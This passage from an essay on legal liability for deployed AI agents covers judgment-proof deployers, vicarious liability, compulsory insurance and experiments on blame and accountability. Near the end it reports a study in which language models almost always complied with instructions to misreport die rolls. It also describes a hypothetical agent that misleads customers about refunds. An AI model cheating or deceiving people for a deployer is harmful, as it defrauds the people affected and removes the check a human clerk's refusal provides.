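| Full | $45,000 | $1,000 | $46,000 |

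The retailer takes no care. Under a negligence rule, full care would free the manager from liability, but this would only reduce the cost of full care from $46,000 to $45,000, still far more than $10,000. Victims suffer $100,000 of expected harm a year and recover a tenth of it.

Let y be the manager's assets, up to $1,000,000. Under strict liability, the retailer's total cost is 0.1y with no care, $20,000 + 0.04y with basic care and $45,000 + 0.01y with full care. Basic care becomes the cheapest option when y exceeds about $333,000, and full care when y exceeds about $833,000. Under negligence, full care costs a flat $45,000, so it becomes the cheapest option at a lower level of assets, when y exceeds $625,000.

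| Manager's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Below $333,000 | None | None |
| $333,000 to $625,000 | Basic | Basic |
| $625,000 to $833,000 | Basic | Full |
| Above $833,000 | Full | Full |

This is a stepped version of the first proposition in Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and those above some threshold take more care the more they have. Under negligence, people behave the same way until their assets reach a certain point, below the harm they might cause, and then jump to efficient care. Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce a person's wealth. That assumption fits the retailer example because the retailer pays for the precautions, while the manager's savings are at stake.

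The asset thresholds are the same as those for q, the chance that the deployer has to pay. Collecting only a tenth of the damages weakens the incentive exactly as much as catching the defendant one time in ten. When both problems are present, their effects multiply. If investigators trace the accident to the manager one time in five, the expected penalty for taking no care is $2,000. Perfect tracing raises it to $10,000, which is still too little to justify any precaution, so an expensive identity scheme that always led to this manager would add nothing to the retailer's care.

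It would do little about the activity level either. The retailer goes ahead with a deployment worth $15,000 a year because its total cost is $10,000, even though the true cost is $100,000. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can never lose more than it has.

### Negligence and poor defendants

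In the table, negligence looks better than strict liability for managers who have between $625,000 and $833,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage disappears if careless defendants are excused for accidents that due care would not have prevented. The advantage for defendants who are hard to trace disappears too. A manager must then have $833,000 to be induced to take full care, as under strict liability.

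Negligence keeps its advantage over strict liability when precautions reduce the size of an accident but not its likelihood. Suppose the chance of a bad merge is 10 per cent whatever the retailer does, but a $20,000 backup would cut the harm from $1,000,000 to $200,000. Under strict liability, the backup is worth buying only if the manager has at least $400,000. Under negligence, $200,000 is enough, because buying the backup also removes liability for the remaining harm. The causation rule makes no difference here, because the backup would have prevented $800,000 of harm, which is more than a manager with $200,000 could pay.

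Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also describe defendants who pay for precautions and damages out of the same account, as the owner of a one-person business might. Money spent on care reduces what victims can later collect, so care effectively costs the defendant slightly less than its price, and a person of middling wealth may take too much of it. The discount equals the chance of an accident, or about one cent per dollar at a risk of 1 per cent. Neither this effect nor the choice between liability rules would make a retailer take a precaution if its named human has $100,000.

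### A rich manager without control

Naming someone who can pay is not enough to make the deployer take care. Suppose a manager has $2,000,000 and a fixed salary, and the retailer enters the manager's name on the form after the manager has spent ten years in the job. The retailer no longer has to pay the manager for bearing the risk. The three levels of care cost the retailer $0, $20,000 and $45,000, so it takes none, and the manager stands to lose $100,000 a year. The manager cannot narrow the agent's permissions and can only complain or resign.

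In the equivalence result, the manager had no control over the agent either, but the retailer took full care because the manager's pay rose and fell with the risk. A named human without control can therefore affect care by demanding more money, or by refusing the role until an engineer restricts the agent. This works only if the manager understands the risk and could work elsewhere. Otherwise, liability has to fall on someone who sets the permissions or the budget in order to increase care.

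A manager with full control, by contrast, could spend the retailer's money on precautions to protect personal savings, and might add checks worth far less than they cost or shut down a useful agent. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of this literature, reports Chapman's argument that holding the firm liable protects it from such overcompliance by nervous managers. Sykes adds that a very cautious employee may take too much care, even without the means to pay a judgment, in order to avoid bankruptcy.

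### Whose name the firm will choose

If the law makes only the named human liable and lets the retailer choose that person, the retailer's lowest possible cost depends on the assets of the employee it picks.

| Named human's assets | Care the retailer chooses | Retailer's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | $0 |
| $100,000 | None | $10,000 |
| $500,000 | Basic | $40,000 |
| $1,000,000 | Full | $55,000 |

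Naming the employee with $100,000 in assets instead of the one with $1,000,000 saves the retailer $45,000 a year, all at the expense of victims. The retailer would save the most by naming a straw man who owns nothing. Sykes saw the same incentive in ordinary employment and warned that employers may seek out insolvent employees to bear the risk of dangerous work. Employees with few assets also tend to hold junior jobs, so a retailer that chooses whom to name by how much it saves will usually pick someone with little control over the agent.

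The retailer will not want to protect this employee either. In an example from Sykes, an employee with $10,000 faces a 10 per cent chance of owing $1,000,000. To save the employee's $10,000, the employer would have to promise to pay the whole award, including $990,000 that the employee could not have paid and that would benefit only the victim. The promise would cost the employer an average of $100,000 a year, which is probably more than the employee's wage. The employer therefore leaves the employee exposed, even though it could bear the loss far more easily.

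These predictions apply to a rule that replaces the firm's liability with the employee's. If the retailer stays fully liable and the form only adds a name, whom the retailer names does not change what it expects to pay. It may then name the manager for convenience, or the engineer who can fix the agent.

### Making the employer pay

Vicarious liability removes most of the gain from naming someone poor. The victim can collect from the retailer as well as the manager, so the retailer's costs return to $100,000, $60,000 and $55,000, and it takes full care. According to Kraakman, Kornhauser (1982) and Sykes (1984) wrote the main theoretical papers, and both concluded that the case for vicarious liability grows as the gap widens between what employees own and what they might owe. Vicarious liability has little effect when the employer and employee can both pay and can bargain easily.

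The employer's ability to influence the work matters too. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) distinguishes between employers who can see how carefully their employees work and employers who learn only whether an accident happened. Employers who can see the work can give instructions and check that they are followed. The others have to tie pay to results, which becomes difficult when employees dislike risk or have too little money to pay a penalty. Even an employer that cannot improve anyone's care has to count the accidents as a cost, so vicarious liability can still discourage it from running too many agents.

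Kornhauser's paper also bears on traceability. An outsider may find it very expensive to work out which of a firm's many employees caused an accident. If the firm has to pay whether or not that employee is identified, the victim can leave the search to the firm, which has the records and can discipline the person responsible. If the firm cannot identify anyone either, it can still improve its training or its screening of new staff.

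Vicarious liability can also discourage firms from monitoring their employees. Kraakman describes work by Jennifer Arlen showing that internal monitoring deters misconduct but also produces evidence that others can use against a liable firm when misconduct happens anyway. If the second effect is larger, the firm monitors less. In a related model by Chu and Qian, firms pay only when an employee was negligent, so they have a strong reason to withhold evidence of negligence. Making the firm liable regardless of the employee's fault weakens this motive. Another remedy is to bar the use of a firm's own audits against it, as some environmental rules do. For AI agents, either measure would reduce the liability a deployer risks by keeping honest logs.

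A larger gap is that the doctrine generally covers employees but not independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this rewards firms for handing risky work to contractors who cannot pay, and discourages them from controlling the work directly even when control would be the best way to make it safe. The furniture retailer could hire a freelancer with $20,000 in the bank to run its customer database and the agent. It would then avoid giving detailed instructions about permissions or backups, so that the freelancer still counted as a contractor. The result might be worse than if the retailer had kept the work in house and taken only basic care. The worry has some basis outside the models, as Pommey cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins in which large firms left hazardous production to small firms with few assets.

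### Splitting a penalty between firm and employee

A regulator might prefer to fine both the retailer and the manager. Pommey uses a model that allows any split of the fine to find which one produces the most care. In the model, a firm hires an employee to prevent accidents but cannot observe the employee's effort, so it can reward or punish only the outcome. Nobody knows in advance how much money the employee will have when the fine is due. The regulator collects first, and the firm can recover its own contractual penalty only from what the employee has left.

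Let F be the total fine, α the employee's share of it, and c the amount the regulator can expect to collect from the employee. If an accident happens, the firm and the employee together expect to pay c + (1 − α)F, which is less than F whenever the employee may be unable to pay their share in full. Raising α can lower this total, which leads the firm to spend the same amount or less on prevention. A regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should therefore set α at zero and fine only the firm.

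The effect is easy to see with a total fine of $1,000,000 and a manager who certainly has $100,000.

| Manager's share of the fine | Retailer pays | Manager pays | Total paid | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Full |
| 10% | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Full |
| 50% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | Basic |
| 100% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |

A 10 per cent share does no harm in this version because the manager can pay it. In Pommey's model wealth is uncertain, so even a small share may go unpaid. The equivalence result also held for poor employees in some earlier models, but those models required the firm to leave the employee enough money to pay any fine. Pommey points out that this amounts to putting the whole fine on the firm.

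Pommey's recommendation has limits. The firm may itself be too poor to pay, in which case it is worth fining the employee too. Fining only the firm may also make it give up a worthwhile activity, and can produce too much care if the employee has most of the bargaining power. Pommey also considers two partners who may both be unable to pay. They will arrange for the profits to go to whichever of them faces the smaller fine, so the regulator does best to divide the fine equally, or nearly equally if one partner is richer. Two small companies that jointly run an agent could behave the same way.

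### What prison and professional bans can add

Fines on the firm do not solve every problem, because the firm still has to get its own staff to take care. The engineer who checks large merges can lower the risk of an accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent by reading them properly. Suppose this takes effort that the engineer values at $3,000 a year, and the worst the engineer faces after an accident is a dismissal that costs $40,000 in lost pay. Proper reading then reduces the engineer's expected loss by 3 per cent of $40,000, or $1,200. This is less than the $3,000 of effort, so the engineer approves the merges without reading them.

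An accident would have to cost the engineer $100,000 to make reading worthwhile. The retailer could close the gap with a $60,000 bonus for each year without an accident, but reading prevents only $30,000 of expected harm, so the bonus is worth paying only if the engineer accepts a much lower salary. Sykes (1984) likewise notes that effective rewards can far exceed the value of an employee's work.

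Kraakman reports that Polinsky and Shavell (1993) recommend criminal penalties for employees in such cases, in addition to civil liability for the firm, because an employee with few assets has limited reason to fear a lawsuit or anything the employer can do, but can still be imprisoned. A ban on working in a profession has some of the same effect because it takes future earnings as well as present savings. If a criminal penalty followed every accident, and the engineer feared it as much as losing another $60,000, the engineer would read the merges.

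Polinsky and Shavell would hold the firm strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence. A given penalty then deters carelessness more strongly, because a careful engineer faces none. A penalty equivalent to $75,000 would be enough, since 4 per cent of that is $3,000. Fewer people would also go to prison, which would save the state money. However, the court would have to know whether the engineer read the merges. Employees who face prison will want higher pay, so Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the firm's damages to match. Otherwise the firm would pay for the same risk in both wages and damages, and would run fewer agents than it should.

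Individual penalties are also useful against senior managers. Kraakman discusses Arlen and Carney's argument that damages against a company close to bankruptcy do little to deter executives who commit fraud to save their jobs, because the company may not survive to pay and the executives are acting for themselves. A director who gave a dangerous agent more permissions to improve a failing company's quarterly results would be in a similar position.

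The threat of prison could partly restore the equivalence result. If the customer-service manager feared conviction as much as losing $1,000,000, the manager would demand $100,000 a year to accept the role at a retailer that took no care, and the retailer would find full care cheaper. This works only if the manager understands the risk and can refuse it, and if conviction reliably follows an accident. Criminal courts require strong proof of personal fault, which is hard to find in someone who could not change the agent's permissions, so the threat is most credible for the people who made the decisions.

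### Holding the AI's own company liable

Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable won't be enough, even when investigators can find the right human and that person can pay. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits a murder. Wal-Mart should pay if it encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but usually it could not have known. The employee knew, and could have prevented the murder simply by not committing it. A legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would leave unpunished the person best able to prevent the crime. Humans who run AI agents are often in Wal-Mart's position, since watching every step would use up the time they meant to save.

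Arbel and colleagues write that liability provides no deterrence where the human could not practicably have prevented the harm. This holds better for how carefully people use agents than for how much they use them. Strict liability can limit even harm that no available precaution would prevent, because it makes people use fewer agents.

The law would need a way to pick out AI entities that pursue a coherent set of goals in order to influence AIs directly. Arbel and colleagues call this thick identification. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. Sanctions against the wrong copy of an AI model would fail in the same way.

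Their A-corp, a company that AIs run and humans own, is meant to solve this without requiring anyone to count AIs. The company holds money and property, signs contracts and can be sued. An AI manager holds its master key and gives other AIs limited permissions, such as inspecting network settings without changing them or spending up to $100. AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a court can take both from the company, so the manager has a reason to obey the law and keep the key away from AIs with other goals. A-corps that make bad choices should run out of money and disappear. A public registry would let a bank or supplier verify an agent's permissions in milliseconds. The law would eventually require A-corps for AIs that deal with the public.

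The argument depends on AIs responding to the prospect of losing the company's resources. As evidence, Arbel and colleagues cite agents already adapting to costs and obstacles, and a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal payoffs. But even an AI that responds perfectly to money will count only the money the company has. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners can normally lose only what they put in. An A-corp with $100,000 that runs the retailer's database faces the same costs as the manager with $100,000: $10,000 with no care, $24,000 with basic care and $46,000 with full care. Taking no care is cheapest, so the A-corp takes none, even though it is perfectly traceable.

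Arbel and colleagues expect courts to deal with this by "piercing the veil", making owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, mixes its money with theirs or serves as a cover for fraud. The threat has to be fairly reliable to work. For an A-corp with $100,000 and a rich owner, full care is financially worthwhile only if the court would pierce the veil in about four cases out of five, while basic care requires about one in four. Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules, even unlimited liability, if experience showed a need for them. They start with limited liability partly because it gives people a reason to adopt the A-corp.

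Ordinary companies can already keep assets out of reach of the people they harm. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* (1996) describes firms that place risky work in one subsidiary and valuable property in another, or that borrow against everything they own so that lenders collect before victims do. It predicted that cheap computerised record-keeping would spread these methods until the liability system failed. That was too pessimistic, since large firms still pay damages thirty years later, but AIs that can form companies and do their own bookkeeping would make the methods cheaper still. Banks protect themselves by demanding personal guarantees from the owners of small companies, but a stranger whose data an agent destroys has no chance to ask for one.

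### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Requiring every deployer to buy insurance can protect strangers. Suppose the A-corp with $100,000 must insure against the full $1,000,000 loss and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $100,000 if the A-corp takes no care, $40,000 with basic care and $10,000 with full care. Adding the cost of care brings the totals to $100,000, $60,000 and $55,000 again, so the A-corp takes full care. Companies this poor would rarely buy such cover voluntarily, because nine tenths of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to victims.

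This works only if the insurer can see how much care the deployer takes. If it cannot, the premium is the same for everyone and a fully insured deployer has no reason to take any care, so insurance can increase the risk. A company with $400,000 would take basic care without insurance, since it could lose everything it owns. With compulsory full cover from such an insurer, it would take none, and the risk would rise from 4 per cent to 10 per cent. The premium would rise to $100,000, so the company would at least drop any deployment worth less than that.

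Insurers of AI agents could probably check only some of a deployer's precautions. They could inspect permissions and test whether the agent can reach the backups, but would find it hard to tell whether anyone reads the large merges. The retailer would therefore take basic care but skip proper checking, saving $25,000. Leaving part of each loss uninsured would lead the retailer to pay for the checking only if it had to bear at least $833,000 of the loss itself.

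The alternative is to let only deployers with enough assets run agents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two policies. A minimum asset rule keeps out the deployers who would take the least care and doesn't change anyone else's incentives. But it also keeps out some who should go ahead. For example, an agent might be worth $150,000 a year to a start-up with $400,000 in assets. The start-up would take basic care, and the deployment would cost $60,000 a year, including the harm to others, so a ban would waste $90,000 a year.

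Shavell shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm. In the retailer's case, a deployer with $833,000 already takes full care under strict liability, so requiring $1,000,000 in assets would exclude some companies without making any agent safer. Compulsory insurance does better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but the asset requirement may be better when they cannot. Compulsory insurance also excludes some worthwhile activity, because a deployer may be unable to pay the premium before the benefits arrive.

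LoPucki doubted that governments would demand enough of either, and thought that requiring a modest level of financial responsibility from everyone might preserve liability "only as a ghost of its former self". For example, a policy that covered $100,000 of the retailer's $1,000,000 accident would leave most of the harm with the victims. A registry of agents could make a higher requirement easier to enforce by refusing an identity to any agent without adequate cover. For that purpose, the registry would need to record the deployer and its insurer, but not the name of the customer-service manager.

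## Experiments on who is blamed and on who takes more care

Economic theory predicts how deployers respond to the liability they expect, but not whom people will blame when a human and a machine fail together, or whether someone who has to answer for a machine checks it more carefully. Researchers have tested both questions in experiments. In most experiments on blame, participants read a short invented story, called a vignette, and rate how responsible each party was. Different groups read different versions of the story.

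### A nurse and a triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, contains the vignette closest to the furniture retailer's situation. In it, a hospital's AI system wrongly classes an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it (the easiest person to name), the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it (the deployer).

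The first experiment had 260 participants and gave the nurse one of three roles. A nurse "in the loop" had to authorise each decision before it took effect, a nurse "on the loop" intervened only when necessary, and a nurse "out of the loop" had effectively no control once the system was running. Participants judged the nurse almost identically in the first two roles. When the nurse was out of the loop, ratings of the nurse differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and ratings of the IT staff and the board differed by more than 0.73. Most likely, participants excused a nurse who had no part in the decision and held the IT staff and the board more responsible. Ratings of the AI system were about the same in all three roles.

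These participants did not put much weight on whether a human approves each decision or only supervises, though regulators and scholars do. Authorising every decision takes far more of a nurse's time than stepping in occasionally. If the nurse is blamed equally either way, a board that cares mostly about blame can save that time by having the nurse only supervise, which also gives the nurse less chance to catch an error.

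The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system has to respond reliably to the reasons that the people concerned find morally decisive, and its behaviour has to be traceable to at least one human who understands what it can do and where it fails. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The effect was statistically clear but modest, explaining roughly 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. The nurse's rating did not change, even though the nurse had to work with a badly designed system. This fits the crumple-zone idea, but the higher rating for the board goes against it.

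### Jurors and radiologists

Radiologists already use AI that flags abnormal scans, so researchers can test realistic lawsuits on mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI had also examined the scan and whether it had found the bleeding.

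The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. When both had missed the bleed, that information cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

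Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises a follow-up that the same group published in March 2026. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and that the radiologist had disagreed. In one version the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist looked both before and after seeing it. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for the radiologist who looked twice.

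The radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times, so participants were rewarding the procedure. Hospitals usually decide on such procedures, and a second reading takes staff time. A hospital that skips it to save time leaves its radiologists more exposed in court, but may not face that risk itself. Participants could not say whether the hospital should share the liability, because they judged only the radiologist, not the hospital that bought the AI or the company that made it.

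Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. Patients would then have unnecessary follow-up scans. The mock-jury experiments show why a radiologist might reason this way, but they did not measure how radiologists behave.

Doctors choosing a treatment face a similar incentive. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a vignette about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical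 experts, while American courts leave the decision to juries.

In the vignette, an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor either follows or rejects the advice, and the chemotherapy harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

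| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Each group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed, for either dose. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons and largest, at about three quarters of a point, when German physicians judged a nonstandard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues wanted to know whether malpractice law discourages doctors from using AI. The results are reassuring on that question but less so about human oversight. An engineer at the furniture retailer who overruled the agent and turned out to be wrong would probably look worse than one who made the same mistake on the agent's advice.

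### Drivers of partly automated cars

Most of the early evidence about shared control comes from studies of cars. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which a car kills a pedestrian. One driver is in charge and a backup driver is supposed to correct mistakes. In the cases most relevant here, a human and the car's software fill these two roles, and both fail to avoid the pedestrian. Participants rated the human and the car or its maker on a 100-point scale.

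| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Clear mistakes by both drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Clear mistakes by both drivers | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Clear mistakes, told as a newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | As in study 4, with a nationally representative American sample | 2.6 |

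Participants blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied widely. It fell from 10.7 points in the fourth study to 2.6 in the fifth, which used a different sample. The bias seems real, but it may be small among the kind of people who serve on juries.

Another comparison in the first two studies is more relevant to deployers. Participants gave the car or its maker 75.6 points of blame when the software drove alone, but only 59.5 when a human backup also failed to act. When software was both driver and backup, the car or its maker received 68 points, and replacing the backup software with a human reduced this to 57.2. The software in charge made the same mistake each time, so adding a human who failed to prevent the accident reduced the blame on the car and its maker by about 11 to 16 points. This is the most direct experimental support for the scapegoating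 prediction, because it measures how much blame the company avoids as well as how much the human receives. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers to make their cars safer, and that regulators might have to step in.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver could hardly have prevented the crash. Each of their 250 participants read one of five vignettes. In each, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. The driver had been paying attention in some versions and using the entertainment system or daydreaming in others.

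On a 100-point scale, participants blamed the driver about 65 points more than the car and about 56 points more than the manufacturer. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware of the road than attentive ones, and understood that this made it harder to take control. Yet they blamed distracted drivers about ten points more, and it made no difference whether the driver had chosen to look at a screen or had drifted off.

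Some of this is defensible, because a driver has a duty to pay attention. Beckers and colleagues reply that hardly anyone can meet that duty for long, because people lose concentration when they supervise a machine. They also point to other experiments in which the human had no steering wheel, switch or other means of overriding the car, and participants shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. People seem to keep blaming the human if a control exists, even one that is useless in the time available. The furniture retailer's manager might be in this position if they have an off switch but the agent merges several thousand records while everyone is asleep.

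### When people blame the machine

People consider who made the mistake rather than simply blaming the nearest human. Awad and colleagues also described crashes in which the driver in charge was steering correctly and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants gave the driver who had made the mistake 58 to 64 points more blame than the other driver, and it hardly mattered which of them was the machine. The software received most of the blame when it overrode a human who was steering correctly.

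In a more recent experiment, people blamed the human less as the AI did more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults in one Chinese city about a legal decision that went wrong because someone gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In another, it recommended a decision that a human reviewer could revise. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

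Participants' average rating of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 in the first version to 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then to 4.76, so by the last version participants held the AI more responsible than the person who had signed off its work. The crumple-zone idea would suggest the opposite. But Liu and Li changed the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's chance to intervene all at once, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered. Participants were also all between 18 and 35 years old. They rated only the reviewer and the AI, and might have assigned some of the AI's share of responsibility to the court or the developer if they could have rated those too.

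These results are compatible if people blame humans for not using the control they appear to have. Liu and Li's last reviewer had little to do except look for procedural slips, whereas the driver in the car experiments had a steering wheel and an instruction to use it. An approval step makes a named human appear to be in control. But a deployer can add one without giving that person the time or information to exercise control, and onlookers may not notice.

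### Whether accountable people check the machine

In the experiments described so far, participants judged other people. Older experiments tested whether accountability changes the behaviour of the person who supervises a machine, and much of that research was on cockpit automation in the 1990s.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows the over-reliance on computer aids that accountability would have to correct. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted the other instruments. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate, yet they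 followed an average of 3.92 of the wrong instructions.

These students failed to check the aid even though they believed it missed some events. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. The aid also improved their overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7, so a company that looked only at averages could easily miss the new kind of error.

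*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two experiments on accountability, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who considered themselves accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance, which depended instead on whether they already felt accountable.

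Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, so the feeling may not cause the checking. Professional pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter may be able to add little accountability. Either explanation is discouraging for a rule that works by putting a name on a form, because a form that makes someone accountable cannot easily make them feel accountable.

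Students are easier to influence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students relied less on a faulty aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, found that accountability changed how much 40 participants shared when working with an AI, which is different from taking more care.

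The students who improved had what they needed to catch the machine's mistakes. In the flight task, the correct reading was on the same screen as the wrong instruction, so paying more attention was enough. The furniture retailer's manager may never see the records the agent proposes to merge, so more effort would not help much unless the retailer also provided access to the records and time to read them. The automation in these experiments was also much simpler than an AI agent, which can take many steps before anyone checks its work.

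### Who asks the questions, and when

Accountability can also make judgment worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when it reduces biases, has no effect or amplifies them. Tetlock summed up the findings in a 2017 interview with Government Executive, saying that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and that those that do are quite specialised.

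The useful kind of accountability requires people to expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". These conditions matter because people who know what their audience wants can simply provide it, and people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. Someone who can do neither has to think about what might be wrong with the decision.

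A typical named-human rule would create few of these conditions. Suppose the furniture retailer's directors approve the agent and then enter the manager's name as the responsible human. The manager knows that the directors want to keep using the agent, and faces difficult questions only after an accident, with months of approvals to defend. Based on the research, the manager would probably produce careful paperwork and good excuses, but not necessarily make better decisions.

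The retailer could do better by telling its engineer in advance that an outside auditor will pick some merges at random and ask why the engineer approved them. The engineer would not know which answer the auditor preferred. This requires an internal record of who approved each merge, but it does not require a public register or a fine.

It also matters whether people are questioned about how they made a decision or about its result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes experimental research that favours judging people by how they reached a decision, but it also finds blind spots in that research. Penalising the named human whenever an agent caused harm would mean judging them only by results. Strict liability also judges firms by results, but the psychological research gives some support to Polinsky and Shavell's view that the law should punish employees only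 for carelessness.

Hall (2015) lists harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people. The waste resembles the unnecessary follow-up scans that Baird fears, and the loss when an overcautious manager shuts down a useful agent.

### Passing the decision to someone else

A deployer delegates decisions to an agent and may assign responsibility for them to an employee. Experiments on delegation resemble the deployer's situation more closely than experiments on oversight do, because participants in delegation experiments keep the profits and decide whether or how to delegate.

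In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let participants choose a fair or an unfair division of money or leave the choice to someone else. Other participants could then punish them. Delegating effectively shifted responsibility for an unfair result, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive to delegate. Because the person who received the decision could still choose the fair division, the experiment shows that people can shed blame by passing on real power, which is different from giving someone the blame while keeping the power.

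In the first study in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The machines differed in how precisely participants had to instruct them.

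| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine delegated to it. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions, such as turning the dial to profit, make cheating easier because people can leave the method to the machine, without having to tell it to lie or admit to themselves that they are doing so.

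The researchers also tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions that 390 people wrote asked for at least some cheating, and there was no sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents often refused to cheat even though they earned more by complying. Three of the four language models complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth with 79 per cent. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently, but the results show that deployers who replace a clerk with an agent can lose the chance that the clerk would refuse to cheat.

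The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. Adding a ban takes little effort for one task, but the approach is hard to extend to an agent with many tasks, because someone has to anticipate each kind of misconduct and forbid it.

These experiments suggest that a log of instructions would do little to deter a deployer who gives an agent only a goal. If the furniture retailer told its agent to keep refunds as low as possible, and the agent then misled customers about their rights, the log would contain no order to mislead anyone. A rule that held the retailer responsible for whatever the agent did would remove that excuse. California's ban on the autonomy defence partly does this. Whether such a rule would make people more honest is untested, because nobody in the die-roll studies faced a fine for cheating.

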